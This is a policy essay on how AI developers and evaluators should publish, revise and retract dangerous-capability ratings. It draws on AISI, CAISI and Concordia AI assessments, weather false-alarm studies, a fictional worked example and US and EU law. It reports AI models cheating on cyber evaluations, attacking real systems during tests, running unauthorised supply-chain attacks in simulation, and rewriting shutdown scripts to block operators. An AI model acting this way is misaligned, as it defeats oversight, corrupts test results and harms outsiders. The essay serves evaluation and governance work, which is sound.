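AISI has published results that developers would not have advertised. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack corrupts software that other people will later install.) In July it reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so AISI was also disclosing a weakness in its own scores.

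AISI still depends on companies' cooperation. It has research agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and an evaluator may hesitate to embarrass a company whose help it will need later. AISI's findings about Astra are some evidence against this, since it published them less than a month after the model's release.

The threat to AISI's access in autumn 2026 came from the US government. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*). A senior US official justified this by saying "they're American companies". Kelly also reported that Anthropic had declined to submit another model to AISI earlier that month.

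The White House dropped the request within about three weeks, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Even a brief refusal matters because AISI normally tests models before release, when its findings can still affect the developer's decision. By contrast, a government that disliked an asteroid's rating could not have stopped foreign astronomers from observing the asteroid.

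### When the checks themselves are dangerous

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents attacked real people and organisations during a test in July. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, explains that before resuming most of its evaluations, AISI tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reassessed how it designed them.

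The pause overlapped with OpenAI's release of Astra, the first model the company had rated "Critical" for cyberattacks. AISI still ran simulated exercises on Astra, so the model did get some outside testing.

AISI's new controls may also affect the results. It had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it. Limiting that access makes the agents less likely to harm outsiders, but they may also perform worse than an attacker's agents would, which could lead evaluators to underestimate the danger. Astronomers don't face this trade-off because observing an asteroid doesn't change its path.

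Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for the same reason, after discovering that Claude had hacked real systems during tests. The pause was a sensible precaution, but it left Anthropic with fewer outside testers. A company with something to hide could give the same explanation, so outsiders need to know when a pause will end and who decides.

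RUSI (2026), a report from a London security think tank, treats access and security as a problem to solve together. Evaluators with deeper access can make better assessments, but each person or system with access is another possible route for theft or misuse. The report proposes shared definitions of access levels, secure ways to provide each one, and regular feedback between the parties. Google supported the project, which is a reason to read the recommendations closely, though a developer is also likely to know a good deal about the security risks.

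### Official tests with unpublished standards

The US government has its own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When CAISI and AI companies agreed on voluntary tests after the Mythos announcement, Cybersecurity Dive noted that it was unclear what standards the agency would use. President Trump then ordered a framework for testing whether advanced models could carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had completed the framework by early August but had not made it public. Companies could choose whether to take part.

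Officials have good reasons to keep some test questions secret, but they could publish the rules for turning results into a rating without revealing the questions. If they don't, outsiders cannot tell whether two companies were treated equally or whether a model passed because officials had changed the standard.

The question matters more when the government also decides who may use a model. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials therefore had an interest in how dangerous a model appeared, since a high rating would help justify their control. They were also in a public dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. This does not prove that they distorted a test, but outsiders could not check because the framework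 was unpublished.

### An evaluator the developer pays

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, instead commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to assess one of its models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) sets out the terms. The two sides agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek could not review, change or veto the findings.

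These terms remove the most obvious ways for a client to influence a report, but an evaluator may still feel pressure to please a client that could hire it again. A developer that expects bad results can also decide not to commission an assessment. DeepSeek's willingness to pay for this one is therefore a mildly good sign about its model, but we can't infer anything from it about models whose developers didn't commission assessments.

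Concordia AI tested the model for risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, manipulation and loss of control. It concluded that the model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the leading closed and open-weight models in all five areas. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

Some of the findings were unflattering. When Concordia AI's testers adapted their attacks to get round the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The model also rewrote shutdown scripts in ways that would have stopped its operators from turning it off, in 40 per cent of the relevant tests without additional guardrails and 12 per cent with them. Concordia AI warned that the model often recognised tests of this type, so the percentages may not reflect its behaviour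 in ordinary use.

Although Concordia AI was independent, it tested the model only through an API, which lets a customer send requests to a model and receive its answers. Such tests cannot show what an open-weight model would do after someone had downloaded and retrained it. Concordia AI published its findings in late November, more than three months after the August date in the version's name, so people who used the model in the meantime did so without those findings.

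Two evaluators with different funders had reached broadly similar conclusions about an earlier version, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI found in April 2026 that it was about eight months behind the frontier across a range of abilities. AISI tested only cyber skills and found that it performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before it. An American agency might like to report that a Chinese model is behind, and an evaluator paid by DeepSeek might like to report that the model is not very dangerous, so both could have a reason to understate its abilities. AISI's estimate is useful because Britain had less at stake in the comparison. The gap it found in cyber skills was smaller than CAISI's overall figure.

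## How people respond when a warning is revised or withdrawn

Issuers may soften a rating because of commercial pressure, but also because they fear that people will stop listening if a warning comes to nothing. Emergency managers have this worry about floods and bushfires, and Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, describes how it can tempt them to play down a threat or delay a warning. Researchers call the feared loss of trust the *cry-wolf effect*, after the fable of the shepherd boy whose false alarms taught his neighbours to ignore him.

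Much of the research on how people respond to revised or withdrawn warnings concerns the weather, because forecasters issue many warnings and everyone soon learns what happened. Repeated false alarms can reduce trust, but researchers disagree about whether people then take fewer precautions. In most experiments on changing forecasts, forecasters lost more trust by being wrong than by changing their forecast.

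### False alarms on icy roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested the cry wolf effect in a laboratory. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details. They recruited 388 students and analysed the results of 354. Each student decided whether to salt roads on 60 imaginary nights. Salting cost 1,000 virtual dollars and not salting on a freezing night cost 5,000, so salting was cheaper on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 per cent.

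A computer program advised most of the students to salt when the chance of freezing reached 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group. A higher threshold produced fewer false alarms but left more freezing nights without a warning.

| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salting | Nights with that advice | Share that were false alarms | Freezing nights missed (of 18) | Average trust (1 to 6) |
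|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 |

Trust rose by a total of 0.43 points as false alarms became rarer. That is about half the typical spread of individual answers (a *Cohen's d* of roughly 0.5), a medium effect by convention. But the students with the fewest false alarms, who trusted the forecasts most, followed the advice least. Their choices matched the advice no more often than those of students who had never seen it. LeClerc suspects that the freezes that the forecasts missed discouraged them from following the advice.

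Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent made no significant difference to trust, decisions or willingness to follow the advice. At the 20 per cent threshold, however, showing students the chance of freezing alongside the advice improved their decisions (d of about 0.9) and made them follow the advice more often (d of about 0.6). Their trust was also higher (d of about 0.4), though that difference could have been due to chance.

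In an earlier version of the task, students followed the program's advice for only three nights on average before giving up. LeClerc also found that when the first batch of forecasts was poor, trust did not recover after the forecasts improved. A new issuer's early mistakes may therefore be especially damaging, although the students had only one session to change their minds.

The icy-road experiment covered a narrow range of false-alarm rates, from 53 to 68 per cent. If astronomers issue a notice whenever the chance of an asteroid impact reaches 1 per cent, and their probabilities are calibrated, about 99 of every 100 notices issued at that level will end without an impact. The experiment can't establish how people would respond to a rate that high.

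### Tornado warnings and what people did

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used casualty records from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas with different false-alarm rates. It estimated that a similar tornado would kill 12 to 29 per cent more people and injure 14 to 32 per cent more in an area where the rate was one standard deviation higher. It also estimated that a national fall in false alarms over those years had reduced deaths by 4 to 11 per cent.

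Those are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter could not tell whether people had ignored the warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked 804 people about this directly, within a month of severe weather in their area. If a county's false-alarm rate was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18 per cent lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39 per cent lower.

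Almost two thirds of those surveyed rated the frequency of local false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. People's ratings also did not predict what they did. The explanation therefore cannot simply be that people lost patience with a service they knew to be unreliable. They may have reacted to experiences they could not accurately report, or the counties may have differed in some way that the researchers did not measure. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about their result, partly because most earlier research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods had found no cry-wolf effect.

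*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a later and larger study, surveyed 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states. It found that the actual false-alarm rate for tornado warnings in a respondent's county did not predict whether they had taken protective action after a past warning. Respondents guessed on average that 39 per cent of local warnings were false alarms, but the actual figure was about 87 per cent. Calculating roughly from the published figures, the margins of error exclude an effect as large as the one Trainor and colleagues found.

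That isn't conclusive, because a typical county in the survey had received only about 13 tornado warnings in five years. Its false-alarm rate was therefore a crude measure, and crude measures tend to hide real effects. Respondents also had to remember what they had done.

Lim and colleagues asked how people feel when a tornado warning turns out to be false. On a five-point scale, relief was 1.63 points higher than during a warning and gratitude was 1.38 points higher, while anger hardly changed. About 58 per cent expected to be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, though 44 per cent also expected to be more critical of it. People often don't do what they predict, so these answers are weaker evidence than the casualty records. The answers still suggest that many people see a withdrawn warning as good news.

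### Changing a forecast or getting it wrong

On a Wednesday in October 2016, forecasters in western Washington State warned of destructive winds that Saturday. By late Friday they could see that the chance of an extreme storm was falling, but they did not immediately lower the public forecast. Saturday was windy, but the extreme storm did not arrive, and critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) uses this case to show the risk of sticking to a forecast in order to look consistent.

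Three experiments compared two ways a forecast can lose trust, by being revised and by being wrong. Students received one snow forecast two days ahead and another one day ahead, then advised a school whether to close. The rule was to close for six inches of snow or more. Some forecasts changed between the two days and others did not, and the second forecast was either exactly right or off by two inches. After learning how much snow had fallen, the students rated their trust from 1 to 6.

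| Experiment | Students analysed | Trust lost when the forecast changed | Trust lost when it was wrong | Trust if changed but right | Trust if unchanged but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 0.14 (d = 0.24) | 0.42 (d = 0.79) | 3.25 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 162 | 0.20 (d = 0.34) | 0.39 (d = 0.69) | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 158 | 0.35 (d = 0.61) | 0.45 (d = 0.79) | 3.21 | 3.11 |

In all three experiments, forecasters lost more trust when they were wrong than when they changed their forecast. Dividing the drop in ratings by the spread of the ratings gives effects of about 0.5 for errors and 0.2 to 0.4 for changes, which are smaller than the published effects but in the same order. A forecaster who changed to the right answer kept more trust than one who stayed with the wrong answer, although in the third experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

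In the third experiment, every change also crossed the six-inch line, whereas only half of the earlier changes had. This may explain why changes reduced trust more there. If so, moving a rating across a threshold, as from Torino 2 to Torino 4, could damage trust more than a change of the same size within a level. But the third experiment also included cases where the revision replaced a correct forecast with a wrong one, which could have annoyed people for a different reason.

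The students used the revisions sensibly, relying mainly on the newer forecast. In the first experiment, an extra inch in the newer forecast raised their own estimate by 0.83 inches, compared with 0.11 inches for an extra inch in the older one. They also became more cautious after a change. In the second experiment, when the latest forecast was four inches, they closed schools 23 per cent of the time if the forecast had changed and 9 per cent if it had not.

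People may still mistake a change for a trend. Burgeno and Joslyn cite evidence that people expect a forecast that has risen to keep rising. Someone who watched the odds of an impact by 2004 MN4 go from 1 in 300 to 1 in 45 in two days could easily have expected them to keep rising, though a calibrated probability has no predictable trend.

A later experiment cast doubt on whether revisions harm trust at all. In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) showed students 130 pairs of historical snow forecasts and analysed 398 students' answers. Each inch of change between the two forecasts raised the odds of a higher trust rating by about 8 per cent, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Each inch of forecast error raised the odds of a lower rating by about 15 per cent. Adding the chance of six inches or more of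 snow to the forecasts cut the odds of a lower rating by about 20 per cent.

The researchers suggest that a change may have alerted students to the uncertainty and made them more careful. The harm from a revision therefore seems to depend on the circumstances, whereas errors did harm in all four experiments.

### Numerical ranges and vague caveats

An issuer can also admit before any revision that a figure is uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this reduces trust. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher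 or lower".

On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the number alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Across four pooled experiments with a total of 4,249 participants, the range slightly lowered trust in the number (d = 0.15) and had almost no effect on trust in its source (d = 0.03). The sentence lowered both more (d = 0.55 and 0.21). Adding only the word "estimated" did not lower trust, but it also did not make readers think the number was uncertain.

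The researchers repeated the test on the BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Readers who were shown the rate with a range (3.9 per cent, "between 3.7% and 4.1%") thought it less certain than those who were shown 3.9 per cent alone, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found a similar pattern among 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Giving a range around the share of older patients needing hospital care lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a 7-point scale, and a vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the sentence significantly reduced trust in the source. In a second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, a range had no detectable effect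 on trust even when the figure was a forecast of deaths. Kerr and colleagues acknowledge that in another team's study, people who saw a range of possible future deaths reported less trust in scientists generally.

Two further tests come closer to a provisional rating because they warned readers that information might change. Kerr and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read an estimate of Britain's economic output. Adding that it was "likely to be revised as updated information becomes available" did not affect trust in the source. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* reports a test of a banner saying that the search results below it were "changing quickly", which also had no effect on trust. But a banner about the reputation of the sources lowered trust in accurate results by about a quarter of a point. Neither test showed whether warning readers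 in advance protects trust after the information is revised.

In its first announcement about Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level. That statement was as vague as the sentences in these experiments. The comparison is loose because the experiments concerned quantities that statisticians had measured, while OpenAI may have had no defensible number to give.

### Readers who may never learn the outcome

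None of these studies tested asteroid or AI ratings. The students in the snow and ice experiments saw between 24 and 130 forecasts each and learned the result of every one within minutes. Readers of AI ratings see far fewer, usually for a different model each time, and may never find out whether a model could have caused the harm it was rated for. They have little chance to learn the issuer's accuracy, the factor that most affected trust in the experiments.

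Readers of AI evaluations are more like the students in Burgeno and Joslyn's 2020 study just before the snow fell. The students had seen a forecast change but did not yet know whether it was right, and their trust was lower by 0.14, 0.19 and 0.32 points in the three experiments. If AI readers respond in the same way, a single revision would reduce their trust in a developer only slightly, though the students knew they would find out whether the forecast was right.

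When an issuer leaves questions about a revision unanswered, people have more reason to ask about its motives. Burgeno and Joslyn distinguish *calculative trust*, which depends on past performance, from *relational trust*, which depends on the issuer's intentions and attitudes. They measured only calculative trust. The BBC readers already rated the official statisticians highly for trustworthiness, at 5.28 out of 7. An AI developer that lowers a danger rating just before selling the model may lose relational trust that a weather service or statistics office would keep.

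Asteroid ratings fall between the two. The public usually learns the outcome, as an all-clear. There have been only two serious warnings so far, so people have had little chance to tire of them.

The reason for a withdrawal may also matter. More than 80 per cent of the people Trainor and colleagues surveyed took a false alarm to mean a predicted event that did not happen. Over three quarters of those people raised the question of blame unprompted. Some thought a false alarm was a reasonable warning about a storm that failed to develop, while others thought it was a mistake or even a lie. This distinction is close to the one between a superseded rating and a retracted one. Nobody told the students in the snow experiments why a forecast had changed, so the results cannot show how much an explanation would help.

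### Officials, security teams and investors

A false alarm costs some people much more than others. The students on the icy roads should have salted at a 20 per cent chance because salting cost a fifth as much as the penalty. If an emergency software repair costs a company 10,000 dollars and a break-in would cost it a million, its security team should make the repair whenever the chance of a break-in is above 1 per cent. At a 2 per cent chance, 98 out of 100 repairs would be unnecessary, but making the repair every time would still halve the expected cost.

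Security teams also get many alerts, so they resemble the weather users more than the general public does. Research on drivers offers a rough comparison. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), drivers ignored warning sounds whether the system was fairly reliable or not. Earlier simulator studies had mixed results on whether more false alarms make drivers less likely to respond. In one, false alarms helped, because drivers who had stopped relying on the system coped better when it missed a hazard. A security team that checks every alert for itself might benefit in the same way, but it would have less time for repairs.

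People hold officials responsible for failing to warn of a disaster. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* (2026) compares several volcanic crises. In 1976, officials evacuated people around La Soufrière in the Caribbean and the expected eruption did not come, yet later reviewers judged the decision justified. Failures to warn before the disasters at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand brought lasting criticism. Officials therefore have good reason to accept many false alarms, although an evacuation is expensive and evacuees may judge it differently.

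Investors may sell shares in a developer too cheaply if a rating makes its model look too dangerous, or pay too much for them if it makes the model look too safe. In an experiment that Burgeno and Joslyn cite, participants playing investors trusted accurate financial analysts more and were more willing to buy their future reports. A precautionary classification deliberately leans towards danger, which a security team might want, but it could mislead investors who take it as the developer's best estimate.

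## How to publish a capability rating that may be revised

One notice can serve both investors and security teams if it gives the test result separately from the rating and explains how the developer got the rating from the result. Readers also need to know who checked the result and what would change the rating.

### Seven steps

Asteroid centres, AI companies and European regulators have each worked out parts of a sound procedure. A developer that combined them would take these steps:

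1. Before testing starts, publish the capability threshold and the result that will trigger a notice, as IAWN did with its 1 per cent rule.
2. Check the data before posting anything. Testers should read a sample of the model's attempts and look for refusals counted as failures, answers the model could have copied, and signs that they tested the wrong version.
3. Have a second team reproduce the result. The Frontier Model Forum suggests separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, and an outside team is better still.
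4. Issue the notice once the result meets the trigger.
5. Update the notice on fixed dates, even if nothing has changed, and correct errors without waiting for the next date.
6. Close the rating with a final notice that gives the reasons.
7. Keep every version public, with a dated list of changes. Anthropic already does this for its safety policy.

The second team should write its own scoring program for at least a sample of the tasks, much as three teams used different methods to measure the same images of 2024 YR4. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI, defines reproducibility as getting consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A team that only reruns the first team's software can meet that definition, but it will also reproduce any fault in the scoring program.

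This checking takes time, and people may already be using the model. As a compromise, the EU code lets a developer deliver its full report up to 15 business days late if the regulator thinks the developer is acting in good faith and the developer supplies an interim report without delay. A developer could do the same in public by issuing its notice after, say, five working days and marking it "not yet reproduced" if the second team has not finished. Developers can apply safeguards before either team finishes. OpenAI, for example, restricted its work on Astra while the evidence was still preliminary.

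A danger rating also advertises how powerful a model is, and no procedure can entirely prevent that. Fixing the trigger in advance at least stops the developer from timing a warning for maximum profit. The developer can also publish results that fall short of the trigger in the same plain format, and keep its notices out of product announcements.

The fixed dates have drawn objections too. A submission on a draft of the EU code, filed in the German parliament's lobbying register as *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, argued that six-monthly reports would take safety staff away from useful work to write redundant documents. It proposed updates only after major changes in a model's risk.

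Anthropic's experience partly supports this objection. In 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days late because its staff were improving the elicitation. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. But if a developer reports only major shifts, readers cannot tell whether it has tested and found none or has stopped testing. A one-line notice that nothing has changed would take little effort and would show readers that the developer is still testing.

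Closing a danger rating is harder for an AI model than for an asteroid. IAWN's final notice on 2024 YR4 gave the threshold for a warning, the peak and final odds, the three centres that had calculated them and the date when the asteroid would fade from view. An AI developer can provide similar details, but it will usually close a rating because it has withdrawn the model, not because it has ruled out the danger. If people have downloaded the model's weights, the developer cannot properly close the rating, but it can stop testing and should announce that it has.

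### The first notice for a fictional model

Suppose a company called Larch releases a model called Wren 2 on 2 March. One of Larch's thresholds is the ability to exploit recently disclosed flaws in well-maintained software without human help. Larch tests the model on 100 such flaws in different programs. It has announced in advance that a model reaches the threshold if it exploits at least 20 per cent of them when given the tools and number of attempts that a well-funded criminal group could afford.

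In the first tests, Wren 2 exploits 14 of the 100 flaws. If these are a random sample of all such flaws, the 95 per cent range for its success rate is about 9 to 22 per cent. Larch rates the threshold as "reached" if the whole range is above 20 per cent, "not reached in these tests" if the whole range is below it, and "not ruled out" if the range includes it. A rating of "not ruled out" or "reached" triggers a notice.

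| What the notice states | Larch's entry on 2 March |
|---|---|
| Model version and tools | Wren 2, build 2.0.3, with a command line and a debugger but no internet access |
| Threshold tested | Exploits recently disclosed flaws in well-maintained software without human help (20 per cent of the test set) |
| Elicitation effort | Three engineers for two weeks, and one attempt per flaw of up to two hours |
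| Capability without safeguards | 14 of 100 flaws exploited, by a version trained not to refuse (95 per cent range: 9 to 22 per cent) |
| Rating | Provisional: "not ruled out" |
| Reason for the precaution | The range includes 20 per cent, and testers have not yet allowed repeated attempts |
| Risk with safeguards | The released version helped with 12 of 400 disguised requests for attacks (3 per cent, range 2 to 5) |
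| Main assumption | The 100 flaws are about as hard to exploit as those that criminals would choose |
| Evidence that would raise the rating | A range wholly above 20 per cent, with more attempts or better tools |
| Evidence that would lower it | Faulty scoring or leaked answers whose correction brings the range wholly below 20 per cent |
| Next review | 27 April |
| Who paid, and who could veto | Larch paid for all the tests. A university team reproduced the score for a fee agreed in advance, and Larch could not veto its findings |

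The EU code already requires developers to give regulators much of this, including how they elicited the model's abilities and how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk from the fully elicited model. Developers must also give regulators at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, to help them interpret the scores. Barnett and Thiergart would add a published list of assumptions, each justified so that outside experts can review the reasoning.

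Readers can use the entry on elicitation to judge how much a score could rise. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites the EU code's requirement that testers' methods match the capabilities of the people who might misuse a model. Developers can unintentionally fall short of this. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts.

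Larch's 14 per cent figure measures what Wren 2 can do, and its 3 per cent figure measures how often the model's safeguards fail, so the two should not be added or multiplied. Concordia AI separated capability from safeguards when it assessed DeepSeek's model, and warned that weaker dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean a lower risk in use.

Concordia AI also stated who had commissioned the work and who could change it. Those details are more useful than the word "independent". The EU code requires an independent evaluator to have no financial dependence on the developer, but people could disagree about whether one fixed fee creates dependence, and readers can decide if the notice gives the terms.

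A range of 9 to 22 per cent can give a false impression of precision, because it allows only for chance in which flaws the testers picked. It leaves out weak elicitation, unrepresentative tasks and scoring mistakes, just as the published margin for Apophis left out a shared measurement error. Larch should print that warning beside the range. Replacing the numbers with a vague sentence would not make the rating more certain, and in experiments vague caveats reduced trust more than ranges did.

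The 20 per cent line is also Larch's judgement, but outsiders can argue for a different one because Larch has published it. If a developer has expert opinion but no defensible figure, it should describe where the experts agreed and disagreed instead of inventing a number.

A notice could also help attackers. Larch can report how many flaws Wren 2 exploited and how much effort the testers made, while leaving out the names of the programs and the testers' prompts. If Wren 2 finds an unreported flaw, Larch can withhold the details until the maintainers have fixed it.

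A developer can hide an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous. Anthropic has committed to disclosing every redaction in its public Risk Reports, and it asks outside organisations that review the reports to comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified. Larch could ask the university team to confirm that nothing it withheld would change the rating.

### Why the notice should not predict a fall to zero

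A developer has no grounds for copying the reassurance in the Torino descriptions that the rating will probably return to 0. New observations rule out an impact for most asteroids, but further tests of an AI model don't tend to lower its rating. Because the model's best score is only a lower bound on its capability, Larch's rating will fall only if someone finds that an earlier score was too high.

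The sentence could also do harm, because a security team that expected the rating of Wren 2 to fall to nothing might put off repairs while it waited. A team that had waited for an all-clear on Astra would have lost 25 days.

If Larch expects the rating to rise, it may seem that it should raise the rating at once, as astronomers would with an impact probability. But Larch's rating describes only what its testers have achieved so far, so Larch should publish its expectations separately, in a sentence such as this:

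> This rating may change after further testing. Larch estimates a 40 per cent chance of raising it by 27 April and a 10 per cent chance of lowering it.

Readers could eventually check whether these forecasts are calibrated. One company would need years to build a useful record, but an industry body could collect forecasts from all its members.

### Raising and lowering the rating

By 27 April Larch's testers have given Wren 2 a tool for searching files and allowed it ten attempts per flaw. Wren 2 now appears to exploit 31 of the 100 flaws.

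> **Notice 2, 27 April.** Larch has raised its rating of Wren 2, build 2.0.3, from "not ruled out" to "reached". The model has not changed. With a file-search tool and ten attempts per flaw, it exploited 31 of 100 flaws (95 per cent range: 23 to 41 per cent). On 2 March, with one attempt per flaw and no file-search tool, it exploited 14. This notice replaces the 2 March rating, which was sound for the tests Larch had run by then. Larch now allows only vetted customers to use the debugger. It has not retested its safeguards against the stronger methods, so the 3 per cent failure rate published on 2 March may be too low. The next review is on 22 June.

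Without the second sentence, many readers would assume that Wren 2 had become more capable, when in fact the testers had become better at using it. Giving the conditions for both scores also lets readers judge how much of the rise came from extra effort.

On 12 May an outside reviewer who is reading Wren 2's attempts finds that it has copied some of its attacks.

> **Notice 3, 18 May.** Larch has lowered its rating of Wren 2, build 2.0.3, from "reached" to "not ruled out". It retracts the rating of 27 April, which rested on a scoring error. Larch had left files on some of its test computers that contained working attacks. Wren 2 copied attacks from these files for 14 of the 31 flaws, and the scoring program accepted them. Larch has removed the files and repeated those 14 tests, in which the model exploited 2 flaws. The corrected total is 19 of 100 (95 per cent range: 13 to 28 per cent). The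 same error raised the score of 2 March from 13 to 14, but this does not change that day's rating. The restrictions of 27 April remain in force at least until the review on 22 June.

Larch could have subtracted the 14 copied attacks and reported a score of 17. That would have counted all 14 flaws as failures, although Wren 2 had never had to exploit them without copying. Repeating the tests showed that it could exploit two of them without help.

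The three notices need different labels. When Larch redoes the April rating with the evidence handled correctly, the result changes to "not ruled out", so it needs to be retracted. When Larch redoes the March rating with a score of 13, the range is 8 to 21 per cent, which still includes 20 per cent, so Larch corrects the score but keeps the rating.

Wren 2 has the same rating in May as in March, "not ruled out", but its valid score has risen from 13 to 19, close to the threshold. A reader who saw only the rating would miss this, so a final notice should list the best valid score as well as the last rating and any retractions.

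Larch gains commercially from a lower rating, so a reduction should get at least as much outside checking as an increase. Keeping the restrictions until June also protects users if the correction contains a mistake.

### What the law requires

The EU code is voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them a year later. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators assume that developers who follow the code comply with the Act.

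Developers that sign the code give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They must update the report if they have good reason to think that something has seriously weakened their case that the risk is acceptable. Examples include a serious incident, a better testing method and signs that the original assessment was inaccurate. They must give the AI Office access to the update within five business days of approving it. The public may get much less, since developers have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

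California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its text, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. The developer sets its own thresholds. It must not make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

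New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has almost the same wording on these points (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*). If Larch had been large enough for all these rules to apply, they would have covered its notices very unevenly.

| Larch's notice | EU code | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional rating at release | Full report to the AI Office, and a public summary where necessary | Public summary at or before release |
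| Higher rating after better elicitation | Update probably required, because the new score weakens the case that the risk is acceptable | No new report required, because Larch has not modified the model |
| Lower rating after a scoring error | Update probably not required, because the new score strengthens that case | No new report required, for the same reason |

The EU code therefore pushes developers to report bad news but does little to make them withdraw a false alarm. Even the six-monthly update might not reveal Larch's scoring error, because developers can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not changed.

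In the two American states, the ban on false statements would matter more. It covers exaggeration as well as reassurance, so Larch would take a legal risk by repeating the score of 31 in a sales document after 12 May. It is unclear from the text whether Larch could leave the April notice online without a correction.

The good-faith exception, which the California State Assembly records as an amendment to the bill, protects provisional ratings. Without it, a developer that published early could face a penalty whenever later tests changed the result. But the exception does not specify how much checking a developer must do before a statement is reasonable. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 rating for biological risk relied on filters that the company had switched off for its contractors. In such a case, a court would have to decide whether the developer should have found the setting sooner.

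The penalties are small for companies of this size. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* gives a maximum of $1 million per violation. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* gives the same maximum for a first violation in New York and $3 million for later ones. In both states only the attorney general can sue. New York counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue is above $500 million, so the maximum first penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

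New York has an explicit penalty of $1,000 a day for leaving false information uncorrected, but it applies to a separate disclosure statement. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* describes that statement as covering matters such as the company's names, addresses and owners. The daily fine therefore would not apply to an uncorrected danger rating.

Existing law offers two ways to fill the gap. First, both states can penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so Larch could make the seven steps enforceable by writing them into its framework, though the risk of a penalty also gives it a reason to leave them out. Second, New York's new oversight office may add publication requirements by rule, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*. It could use this power to require a public correction whenever a developer learns that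 a published rating rested on an error.

The New York office opened its registration website for large developers on 10 November 2026, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit a week later. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The public might therefore never hear of an incident that should change a rating.

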